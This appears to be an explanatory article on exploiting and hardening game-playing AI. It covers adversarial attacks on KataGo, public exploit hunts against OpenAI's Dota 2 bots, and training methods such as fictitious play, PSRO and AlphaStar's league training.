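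The researchers also retrained the runner against its adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer beat the normal blocker. Retraining against both opponents improved its results against the normal blocker, though they were still worse than before any retraining. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so retraining had at least forced them to make physical contact.

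### Public matches in Dota 2

Human players can also look for weaknesses by trial and error, and OpenAI invited them to do this in Dota 2, a video game in which teams try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played one against one and beat several top professionals in August 2017. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) reports that visitors to a gaming event then played over 1,000 games against it, using any means they liked, and found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player got dozens of the game's computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until the program's tower fell for lack of support.

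The later program, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team of five and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out how far people could exploit it or reliably beat it (OpenAI, 2019). In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that it played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned. Excluding those games, the program's win rate was 99.0%.

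Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. One team won ten, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), so at least 24 of the other 28 won only once. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the ten wins came in a row and that the team consistently used split-pushing, attacking different parts of the map at once. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, which split-pushing avoids. This team seems to have found a repeatable weakness, but its ten wins can't show how well the tactic would work for others.

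The public matches were a much weaker test than the attack on KataGo. Teams played an average of just over two games each, while KataGo's adversary played about a million. The program may also have changed during the event, since its training run officially ended on April 22, the day after the event closed. The 99.4% win rate mostly shows that few teams could find a winning strategy in a couple of attempts.

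### What the attackers needed

The adversary trained against KataGo needed a copy of KataGo that it could query in any position. Without further training, the attack worked poorly against other programs, and it could be less effective even against another version of KataGo. By the end of its training, the adversary that used the passing loophole won nearly every game against the latest version of KataGo without search, but only about 22% of its games against an earlier, weaker version.

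The adversary also needed unlimited rematches. It could lose thousands of games without penalty, and KataGo retained nothing from one game to the next. The published older versions of KataGo helped too, because the adversary could beat them while it was still weak.

The cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days of computing and the attack using the passing loophole took about 20, while the attacks on simulated robots needed only a few hours on ordinary processors. The attackers also needed the victim to stay the same while they trained, since an update could have made that training less useful.

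Most of these requirements apply only to finding a weakness for the first time. Once the adversary had found the cyclic attack, Pelrine could use it with only the game records, his own skill at Go, and an opponent that still had the weakness.

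## How do fictitious play and PSRO build a strategy out of best responses?

KataGo's attackers trained a best response to a fixed player. Developers can do the same to their own player before they freeze it. They find a response that beats the current strategy, store it as a training opponent, and train again. Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are two procedures for doing this. Both keep earlier responses as opponents, which the simplest kind of self-play does not.

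### Why self-play can go in circles

In the simplest kind of self-play, each new version of a program learns to beat the version before it. This works well if a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones, but in a non-transitive game it may not. If the first version of a rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. A developer who compared only neighbouring versions would see each one beat its predecessor in every round, even though every version has an exploitability of 1.

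The third version loses to rock because it practised only against paper. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in research that evolved competing populations of programs. A trait could die out because it seemed useless against the current opponents, then become useful again later, so the researchers began storing old strategies in archives.

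A program with an archive still needs a rule for weighting each old strategy. Fictitious play gives every past choice equal weight.

### Fictitious play

George Brown published fictitious play in 1951. In this procedure, two imaginary players play the same game repeatedly. Before each round, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the other's mixed strategy, and chooses a best response to it. Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, presents this both as a model of how people might learn and as a way to compute an equilibrium, since one computer can play both sides.

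If both players in rock-paper-scissors break ties by preferring rock to paper and paper to scissors, they make the same choice in every round.

| Rounds | Both players choose | Totals so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | 0.19 |
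| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | 0.16 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 0.11 |

In round 1 there is no history, so all three moves tie and the tie-breaking rule selects rock. In round 2 the opponent has only played rock, so paper is best. After round 3 the history is one rock and two papers. Paper and scissors do equally well against it, so the rule keeps both players on paper for one more round. Scissors then becomes the best response. In general, each run of identical moves is two rounds longer than the last (Wang, 2025, *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*).

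The players cycle through the moves as they do in self-play, and in any round each plays a single move, which has an exploitability of 1, but the average of their play improves. After 36 rounds the average is 22% rock, 33% paper and 44% scissors. After 900 rounds it is 31% rock, 33% paper and 36% scissors, with an exploitability of about 0.02.

We can see why by giving each move a score equal to the points it would have earned against the opponent's whole history. The average strategy's exploitability is the highest score divided by the number of rounds. While both players choose rock, rock's score stays the same, because rock draws with rock, and paper's score climbs until it passes rock's. The highest score therefore increases only when the players switch moves, and by at most one point each time. Runs of the same move keep getting longer, so switches become rare. After 900 rounds, the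 players have made only 30 runs and the highest score is 20, so the exploitability is 20/900.

A more general argument applies to any game in which the averages converge. Each player's average consists of actions that were best responses to the opponent's average at the time. Once the averages have almost stopped changing, any action a player still uses regularly must be a best response to the opponent's final average. Each final average is therefore a mixture of best responses to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

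Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies in fictitious play get arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria. If there are several equilibria, the averages may keep drifting among them, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games in which no tie-breaking rule can stop the drift. The drift does not weaken the resulting strategy, since every equilibrium strategy in such a game has an exploitability of zero.

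### How slow it can be

In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in every two-player zero-sum game. Robinson's proof guarantees only a far slower rate, proportional to $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ when the players have $m$ and $n$ actions. With ten actions each, a tenfold improvement could take $10^{18}$ times as many rounds.

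Karlin's conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan gave the first counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but they let an adversary break each tie in whichever way slowed the process most. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, the conjecture holds for some families of games. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved it for payoff tables whose entries are zero off the diagonal in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), and *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proved it for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors in which both players start the same way.

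Wang then found a game with ten actions per player in which exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/3}$, although no ties occur after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players spend a long time in one copy, move to the next, and eventually return to the first. The payoffs between copies cancel earlier progress, so the players in effect start over each time they return to a copy.

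In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended this result in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the rate is $t^{-1/k}$. They also verified the construction in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. With 11 actions, a tenfold improvement takes 1,000 times as many rounds, and with 76 actions it takes 100 million times as many. No single power of $t$ therefore describes the worst case for all zero-sum games. However, these games are built to be slow, and it is still unknown which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

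Fictitious play is slow partly because players update their strategies in whole rounds. If they adjust their averages continuously, exploitability falls as $1/t$. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists several newer variants, including one in which each player also accounts for the opponent's next move.

### A game in which it never settles

Robinson's theorem does not extend to games in which the players' interests are only partly opposed. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a game in which two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The "matcher" scores a point if the numbers are equal. The "leader" scores a point for being one step ahead around the circle (2 against 1, 3 against 2 or 1 against 3). Otherwise nobody scores. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

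Suppose both players start with 1 and break ties in favour of the lower number. The matcher then plays 1 for 3 rounds, 2 for 11, 3 for 28, 1 for 65 and 2 for 144. Each run is more than twice as long as the one before and longer than all earlier runs combined. In rock-paper-scissors, each run was only two rounds longer than the last, so a single run became a smaller and smaller part of the history. Here the matcher's average keeps circling, just as the individual choices do. It has 64% of its weight on 1 after 107 rounds, 62% on 2 after 251, and 61% on 3 after 565.

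Fictitious play converges in some games that are not zero-sum, including those in which all players receive the same payoff, but convergence is not guaranteed in general. Its proof of safety therefore applies to methods built on it only in two-player zero-sum games.

### Fictitious play with neural networks

Fictitious play needs only a way to find best responses, not the whole payoff table. As Wang notes, this let researchers adapt it to games with many successive decisions, and then to neural networks. In *Neural Fictitious Self-Play*, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, each player has two networks. One learns by trial and error to beat the opponent's average behaviour. The other learns to imitate the first network's behaviour over the whole of training, so it approximates the player's own average behaviour and is the network to keep.

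### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play never discards its early mistakes. The rock from round 1 still counts as much as any later choice, so its influence shrinks only as more rounds are played. In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed an alternative called double oracle, which stores a set of strategies for each player and recomputes their best weights on each iteration. It solves the small game in which the players may use only the stored strategies, finds each player's best response to that solution among *all* the strategies in the full game, and adds these responses to the stored sets.

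Double oracle stops when neither player can do better with a strategy from outside the store. The current solution is then an equilibrium of the full game, because no strategy in that game improves on it. A finite game has finitely many strategies to add, so the process must eventually stop.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this idea to games that are too large for exact calculation and called the result PSRO. Here a stored strategy is typically a whole trained network. The loop has four steps:

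1. Play the stored strategies of one side against those of the other many times, and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a *meta-strategy*, which gives the probability of selecting each stored strategy.
3. Hold the meta-strategy fixed and train a new network against it, drawing one stored opponent for each game.
4. Add the new network to the population, and return to step 1.

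The third step is essentially the attack on KataGo, except that the victim is a mixture and the attacker joins the population afterwards.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, with the equilibrium of the table as the meta-strategy, the loop runs like this:

| Population | Meta-strategy | Exploitability | Next addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
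| Rock, paper, scissors | One-third each | 0 | None needed |

In the second row, the table contains only rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium gives rock no weight, and the new network trains only against paper. So far this is the same as self-play, but rock is still in the population. Once scissors joins, the table shows that rock beats scissors. The next equilibrium uses all three, and no reply can beat that mix.

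With other meta-strategies, PSRO becomes other methods. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives the circular self-play described above, weighting every stored strategy equally gives a form of fictitious play, and using the equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, grew its population by a related method called league training.

### When the population needs every strategy

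In rock-paper-scissors, the population had to include every move before exploitability fell at all, which is PSRO's worst case. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) describes larger versions of the game in which the equilibrium mixes equally over all the moves. A method that adds one deterministic strategy (one that never randomises) at a time must add every move to reach that equilibrium.

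Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that no rule that computes the meta-strategy only from the payoffs among stored strategies avoids this in every game. For any such rule and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after storing all $N$. In a game with many decisions, $N$ can be very large. This worst case need not be typical, though. Lanctot and colleagues point to evidence that in many games, equilibria need a smaller share of the strategies as the games get longer or reveal more hidden information.

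Drawing one strategy for the whole game makes the problem worse. Suppose a match consists of four rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and a player draws one of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" before it starts. The first move is unpredictable, but it reveals the other three. To be safe throughout, the player must be equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors next after any sequence of earlier moves. This requires at least $3^4 = 81$ deterministic strategies, or a single network that randomises at every move.

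McAleer and colleagues introduced Self-Play PSRO, which adds a randomised strategy as well as a best response in each cycle. It trains an extra player against the opponent's current best response while that response is still learning, then stores the average of the extra player's behaviour, as in fictitious play. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 50 moves, a method that stores only deterministic strategies needs all 50. Self-Play PSRO reduced exploitability much faster than such methods in that game and in small forms of poker and Battleship.

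The extra player only roughly approximates an equilibrium strategy, and training it takes additional computation. McAleer and colleagues found that Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than the simpler Anytime PSRO. They suggest switching to Anytime PSRO later in training, but give no rule for when to switch.

### When exploitability rises along the way

Double oracle's guarantee applies to the end of the process, and in a large game developers usually stop long before that. The mixture they have at that point may be worse than an earlier one. In an example from McAleer and colleagues, the second of three strategies beats the first by 1 point, and the third beats the second by 2. A player that starts with only the first strategy has an exploitability of 1. After adding the second, double oracle puts all its weight there, and exploitability rises to 2. (McAleer and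 colleagues add up both players' figures, so they report a rise from 2 to 4.)

This happens because the payoff table leaves out opposing strategies that the population doesn't yet contain. *Anytime double oracle* corrects this by restricting only one player to the stored strategies and letting the opponent use any strategy in the full game. The solution is then the least exploitable mixture of the stored strategies. In the example, this is two-thirds of the first strategy and one-third of the second, with an exploitability of two-thirds. In rock-paper-scissors with only rock and paper stored, it is one-third rock and two-thirds paper, with an exploitability of one-third, compared with 1 for ordinary double oracle.

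With this rule, exploitability cannot rise, because enlarging the population only adds to the mixtures available. But solving a large game with an unrestricted opponent is impractical. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution by training one opponent continuously and repeatedly shifting the mixture's weight towards strategies that do well against it. If the opponent is always an exact best response and each mixture ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the best available, exploitability can rise by at most $2\varepsilon$ from one cycle to the next. A learned opponent is only an approximate best response. In a small version of Battleship, Anytime PSRO's results varied more than ordinary PSRO's, perhaps because each cycle was too short.

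### When the best responses are only approximate

The proof that double oracle ends at an equilibrium assumes that a better reply will be found whenever one exists. PSRO searches for replies with a learning program, which may miss one. If the program finds no improvement, the mixture may be an equilibrium, or the training may have been too short. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for such a result, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". The same limitation applies when a trained attacker fails to beat a frozen player.

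Even an exact best response may add little to the population, because the equilibrium of a small payoff table often gives most of the stored strategies zero probability. A new network trained against that equilibrium may learn to beat the few strategies that are left and do badly against everything else. Lanctot and colleagues addressed this by giving every stored strategy a minimum probability. The new network then trains against all of them, although the mixture it faces is weaker.

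Zhang and colleagues take a more direct approach with Global PSRO. In each cycle, they train several candidate replies against different mixtures of the stored strategies. For each candidate, they estimate how exploitable the best available mixture would be if that candidate joined the population. They keep the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent they trained to make that estimate.

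The comparison of the methods covered several games, the largest being 13-card Goofspiel, in which players secretly bid their cards for a series of prizes. Each method had a total of 153.6 million steps of play. The figures are estimates of the exploitability of the best mixture available from each final population, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Estimated exploitability |
|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
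| Anytime PSRO | 0.191 |
| PSRO with the equilibrium of the table | 0.193 |
| PSRO with a minimum probability for each strategy | 0.366 |

Training the network against every stored strategy gave the worst result here, so broader practice is not automatically better. Global PSRO was less than a quarter as exploitable as ordinary PSRO. But these exploitability estimates may be too low, because they come from trained opponents. An exact calculation required too much computation. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, ordinary PSRO did about as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

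### Reducing the cost

In a two-player game, standard PSRO trains each side's best response separately, with its own set of practice games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) collect one set of games and use it to train both. In Leduc poker, this reduced the number of practice games over 100 cycles from two million to one million.

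The simplest version of this idea failed in Leduc because, when both sides play their current mixtures while collecting data, they rarely reach the situations that a new and better reply would lead to. The most successful remedy let each player follow its half-trained new reply for about half of its decisions. This nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with half the practice games, and adding occasional cycles of separate training removed the remaining difference.

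Bighashdel and colleagues also prove an error bound. If a player departs from its mixture with probability $\delta$, the bound grows by $2R\delta$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At $\delta = 0.5$, the setting that worked best, this additional error equals $R$. No player can ever gain more than $R$ by switching strategies, so the bound is uninformative at that setting and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

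Filling in the payoff table can take even more games than the training. Each new strategy has to play the stored ones, and with more than two players the number of combinations grows quickly. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four players have ten strategies each and every combination needs 1,000 games for a reliable average. Adding the tenth strategy for each player takes about 3.4 million games, whereas training one best response takes around 10,000.

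Liu and colleagues skip these games and fill in a rough table with results from training. They keep only a limited number of strategies, about 30 in their experiments, and remove one of the weakest when they reach that limit. They don't choose it by average score alone, because a strategy that loses to most opponents may be the only one that beats a dominant strategy. Ordinary PSRO took 2.58 times as long as their method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel.

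These savings have drawbacks. The results from training are partly out of date because the new network was still improving when it played those games, so the rough table is a less reliable guide to weighting the strategies at the end. Removing strategies also brings back the risk of forgetting, which the population was supposed to prevent. When Liu and colleagues removed strategies at random, performance became significantly worse, which they attribute to the loss of important strategies.

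### Best responses written as code

A population of neural networks is hard to inspect. Hennes and colleagues replaced the learning program in PSRO with a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes each new strategy as a short computer program. The model's prompt includes the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the current mixture or a description of how they play. In the most elaborate version, a system called AlphaEvolve generates many variations of the new strategy's code and keeps those that score best against the mixture.

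The final mixtures played against the benchmark's 43 rock-paper-scissors programs. With AlphaEvolve, the worst average result against any program was a loss of 25.2 points, while a version of PSRO that trained neural networks lost by up to 423.2. Both follow the same basic loop, so much of the difference probably comes from the quality of the replies.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because uniform random play had a smaller worst loss on the same benchmark and the 43 programs are not the strongest possible attackers. The advantage of the written strategies is that they also won an average of 50.5 points a match and that a person can read them. A simpler version, in which the language model revised its code a few times, won an average of 159.8 points but lost by up to 37.7 to its toughest opponent.

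### The finished player is a fixed mixture

PSRO produces a set of frozen strategies and a probability for each. Before each game, the player draws one strategy according to these probabilities and uses it until the game ends. The guarantee holds only for the whole mixture. The newest strategy is only a reply to the previous mixture, and on its own it may be as exploitable as always playing scissors. The same is true of the latest reply in fictitious play.

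A player like this draws its strategy from the same probabilities in every game, regardless of what earlier opponents did or whether it lost. It can seem adaptable because its play varies from game to game. If the mixture is exploitable, an opponent who finds the best response can keep using it for as long as the player remains in use. The developer could add that response to the population and rerun the loop, but the player cannot do this itself.

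## How does league training look for weaknesses before a player is frozen?

In league training, some networks train only to find weaknesses in the player that the developers intend to use. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the method for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve networks that trained together for 44 days.

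In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units, and there are about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Many armies beat one opposing army and lose to another, so the game is full of cycles. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious play with neural networks did not produce strong players.

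### Main agents and exploiters

All twelve networks began by imitating human players in 971,000 recorded games. They then learned by trial and error against one another and against frozen copies from earlier in training. Each race had one main agent (the player DeepMind meant to use), one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

| | Trains against | Adds a frozen copy to the league | Resets to the imitation network |
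|---|---|---|---|
| **Main agent** | Current main agents in 35% of games, all frozen players in 50%, and in 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| **Main exploiter** | The current main agents | When it beats all three in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| **League exploiter** | All frozen players | When it beats every one of them in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of its copies |

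A main exploiter does much the same job as KataGo's adversary, since it needs to beat only the main agents. If it wins less than 20% of its games, it plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, which are easier to beat. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can counter.

Resetting an exploiter makes it start its search again, which may lead it to a different weakness. The frozen copy of its earlier version stays in the league, and the main agents keep training against it. Main agents never reset, because they have to accumulate defences against everything the exploiters find. By the end of training, the league had stored almost 900 players.

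### Choosing opponents

With hundreds of stored players, a main agent would waste most of its games if it chose opponents at random, because it already beats nearly all of them. AlphaStar's remedy is *prioritized fictitious self-play*. If the learning agent wins a share $w_B$ of its games against a stored player $B$, it selects $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_C f(w_C)},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents $C$. The usual choice of $f$ is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which gives more weight to opponents that are harder to beat. For $p = 2$, which DI-engine's *starcraft player*, an open-source version of league training, also uses, three opponents would share the games like this:

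| Agent's win rate | $(1-x)^2$ | Share of games | Share with $f(x) = x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 21% |

If the agent's win rate against the hardest opponent rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as it learns, that opponent's share of the games falls from 76% to 49%. A higher $p$ gives the hardest opponents a larger share. Setting $p = 0$ would weight all opponents equally, as fictitious play does.

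Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 stored players but only 10% against a hundredth. With equal weights, it would meet the hundredth player in 1% of games and could almost ignore it. With $p = 2$, it would meet that player in about 77% of games. The rule therefore pushes the agent to improve its worst result rather than its average.

But an agent can learn little from an opponent it almost never beats. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about their own strength. Both formulas apply only to opponents already in the league, so the league still depends on the exploiters to find dangerous strategies.

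### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in smaller experiments that used only Protoss players and a single map. They began with main agents alone and varied the choice of opponents. The Elo ratings come from games against a set of test opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate, averaged over training, against the past version of itself that it beat least often.

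| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone came within 21 Elo points of the best method, so a developer looking only at ratings would have seen little wrong. But it typically lost more than half its games against one of its earlier versions. Training only against past versions mostly prevented this forgetting but lowered the rating by about 250 to 380 Elo points. A mixture of the two did best on each measure.

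They then added the exploiters to this mixture.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

To calculate relative population performance, the researchers take two leagues, let each choose its best mixture of stored players, and record how often one mixture beats the other. They describe this as a measure of exploitability, but the opposing mixture can contain only strategies that the other league has already found. It also rates a whole league, while the final AlphaStar used one main agent for each race. (According to DeepMind (2019), an earlier version did use a mixture of agents in its matches against professionals.)

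Among Protoss players in the full league, about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. A cycle counted only if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents were not simply cycling through the same strategies. They also beat a growing share of 17 test opponents that followed particular human strategies and were not in the league.

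The search relied heavily on human play. In another of the small experiments, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149. Exploiters started from the imitation network, and training penalised agents for playing too differently from it. This kept them from spending time on hopeless strategies but probably also made them less likely to find weaknesses that no human style of play would expose. KataGo's adversary, by contrast, started from random weights.

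### What the Battle.net games measured

DeepMind entered the final version of AlphaStar on Battle.net, the official online service for StarCraft II, where it played 30 games with each race. It won 25 with Protoss, 18 with Terran and 18 with Zerg. The service matches players of similar strength, so even a very strong player loses some games. AlphaStar's ratings were higher than those of 99.8% of ranked players on the European server.

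AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't study its earlier games or arrange a series of rematches. DeepMind stopped testing an earlier version when it lost its anonymity after 50 games, and spread the final version's games over several accounts to make it harder to identify. These conditions suit a test of average strength, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play.

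DeepMind published recordings of the games, and other researchers found losses in them that may point to weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that top players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive cannons built near the opponent's base, and that AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing. In another game, described in *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a human player hid a worker on AlphaStar's side of the map, and AlphaStar ignored it and lost to an attack with workers and defensive buildings. A few losses do not establish how often these tactics would work, but an opponent with unlimited rematches could test them.

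### Copying the league with less computing power

Han and colleagues at Tencent first tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league for Zerg players alone. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times as fast, though it also had to learn three races and four maps.

The main agent kept improving, but within five days nearly all the players in the league were building the same five types of unit. An earlier 20-day run with a different network had a similar result. Resetting the exploiters was part of the problem. With AlphaStar's settings, a single exploiter would have needed more than ten days between resets. When Han and colleagues shortened this period, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, which was never reset, and they fell further behind as training went on.

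Han and colleagues gave the exploiters better starting points. They trained six imitation networks on human games that featured particular units or tactics, and started some exploiters from these. Other exploiters continued from old ones. One type resumed from an old exploiter that was slightly weaker than the main agent, winning 20–50% of its games against it. The new league used a much wider range of units, and its main agent lost only one game in short series against three good human players.

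This experiment measured variety by counting units, and that count is only indirectly related to exploitability. A league could build many kinds of army and still miss a damaging strategy, and some matchups may not need much variety. In its recorded Zerg-versus-Zerg games, AlphaStar itself built only four types of unit.

The main agent could also learn bad habits from the exploiters. At one stage, a strong exploiter walled off its base and then attacked from the air. The main agent learned to build anti-air defences whenever it saw a wall, before it had seen any aircraft. This worked against that exploiter, but another opponent could build a wall and attack on the ground.

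### Giving exploiters specific goals

Vinyals and colleagues noticed that AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as training went on, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues at Tencent saw a similar decline when they rebuilt the league with less computing power, but gave a different explanation, which also fits the falling win rate. They thought that exploiters free to try any strategy became less likely to find one that worked as the main agent improved.

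The ROA-Star system assigns most exploiters a strategy from a list of 193 taken from human games. Exploiters given a strategy that the main agent already plays well start from a copy of the main agent and refine its handling of individual units. Those given a strategy that the main agent has trouble carrying out start from the imitation network. An exploiter keeps its assigned strategy until its next reset, so it has time to become good at that strategy. ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict what the opponent is building out of sight, and rewards them for scouting.

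Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days with the same computing resources, then tested the main agents from both against every player in both leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |

The averages differ by about 14 percentage points, but the copy of AlphaStar had at least one opponent it almost never beat. The comparison somewhat favours ROA-Star, because each main agent had already practised against its own league, and ROA-Star's league had the better exploiters.

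A smaller comparison tested the two changes separately and together. After five days, the AlphaStar copy's worst win rate against the other versions' main agents was 6%. Exploiters with assigned strategies alone raised it to 21%, and prediction and scouting alone raised it to 19%. Both together raised it to 50%, so the exploiters account for only part of the improvement.

Huang and colleagues then invited three professionals to play 20 games each against the finished ROA-Star, in two sessions a week apart. The players could study recordings between sessions. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. It finished 10–10 against two of them and 12–8 against the third. Huang and colleagues emphasise that nobody found a strategy that beat it every time. But the two players who drew level after falling behind must have been winning more than half of their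 later games when the series ended.

### The spinning top

Leagues need a large population to cope with cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that this need diminishes as players get stronger. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with stronger strategies higher up. The width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

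The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table that lists who should win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. Nobody trying to win would play this way, but the proof means that training cannot feasibly cover every cycle in the game.

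A simplified model for working out how large a population has to be sorts strategies into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Cycles can occur only within a layer. Suppose the middle layer contains rock, paper and scissors, and the top layer contains a single strategy, which beats all three. A program that stores only its latest strategy, as in plain self-play, may cycle among the three forever. If it stores all three and requires the next strategy to beat all of them, only the strategy in the top layer qualifies.

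Progress is guaranteed if the population is at least as large as the widest layer. If some stored strategy is already above the widest layer, the population only has to be as large as the lowest layer it occupies. Smaller populations are sometimes enough, as in the example, where two stored strategies would do. A program that starts by imitating good human players may therefore need a smaller population than one that starts from random play, because it begins higher up. The required size should also shrink as the program improves. But nobody can calculate the width of a layer in a large game without exploring the whole game, so developers can't use the theorem to work out how many strategies to store.

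Real games do not divide so neatly into layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues also use *Nash clusters*. They find an equilibrium of the full payoff table, put the strategies it uses in the top cluster, remove them and repeat with the rest. A higher cluster never does worse than a lower one when each side uses its best mixture, but a single strategy in the lower cluster may still beat one in the higher cluster.

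"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" analyzes about 1,000 sampled strategies from each of several small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The clusters of strategies were largest at middling strength. In simulated training on these samples, small populations kept cycling through strategies, but in almost every case training reached the strongest strategies once the population exceeded a critical size. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no population size was enough.

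AlphaStar's league had a similar shape, but this is weak evidence about StarCraft itself. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that the earliest players looked especially bad because all the later ones had trained to beat them.

### Why the Go attacks are awkward for this account

KataGo plays better than any human, but it loses to an adversary that novices can beat. Wang and colleagues say this contradicts the expectation that matchups among highly capable Go players are mostly transitive. KataGo's strength should place it near the narrow end of the spinning top, where cycles are rare.

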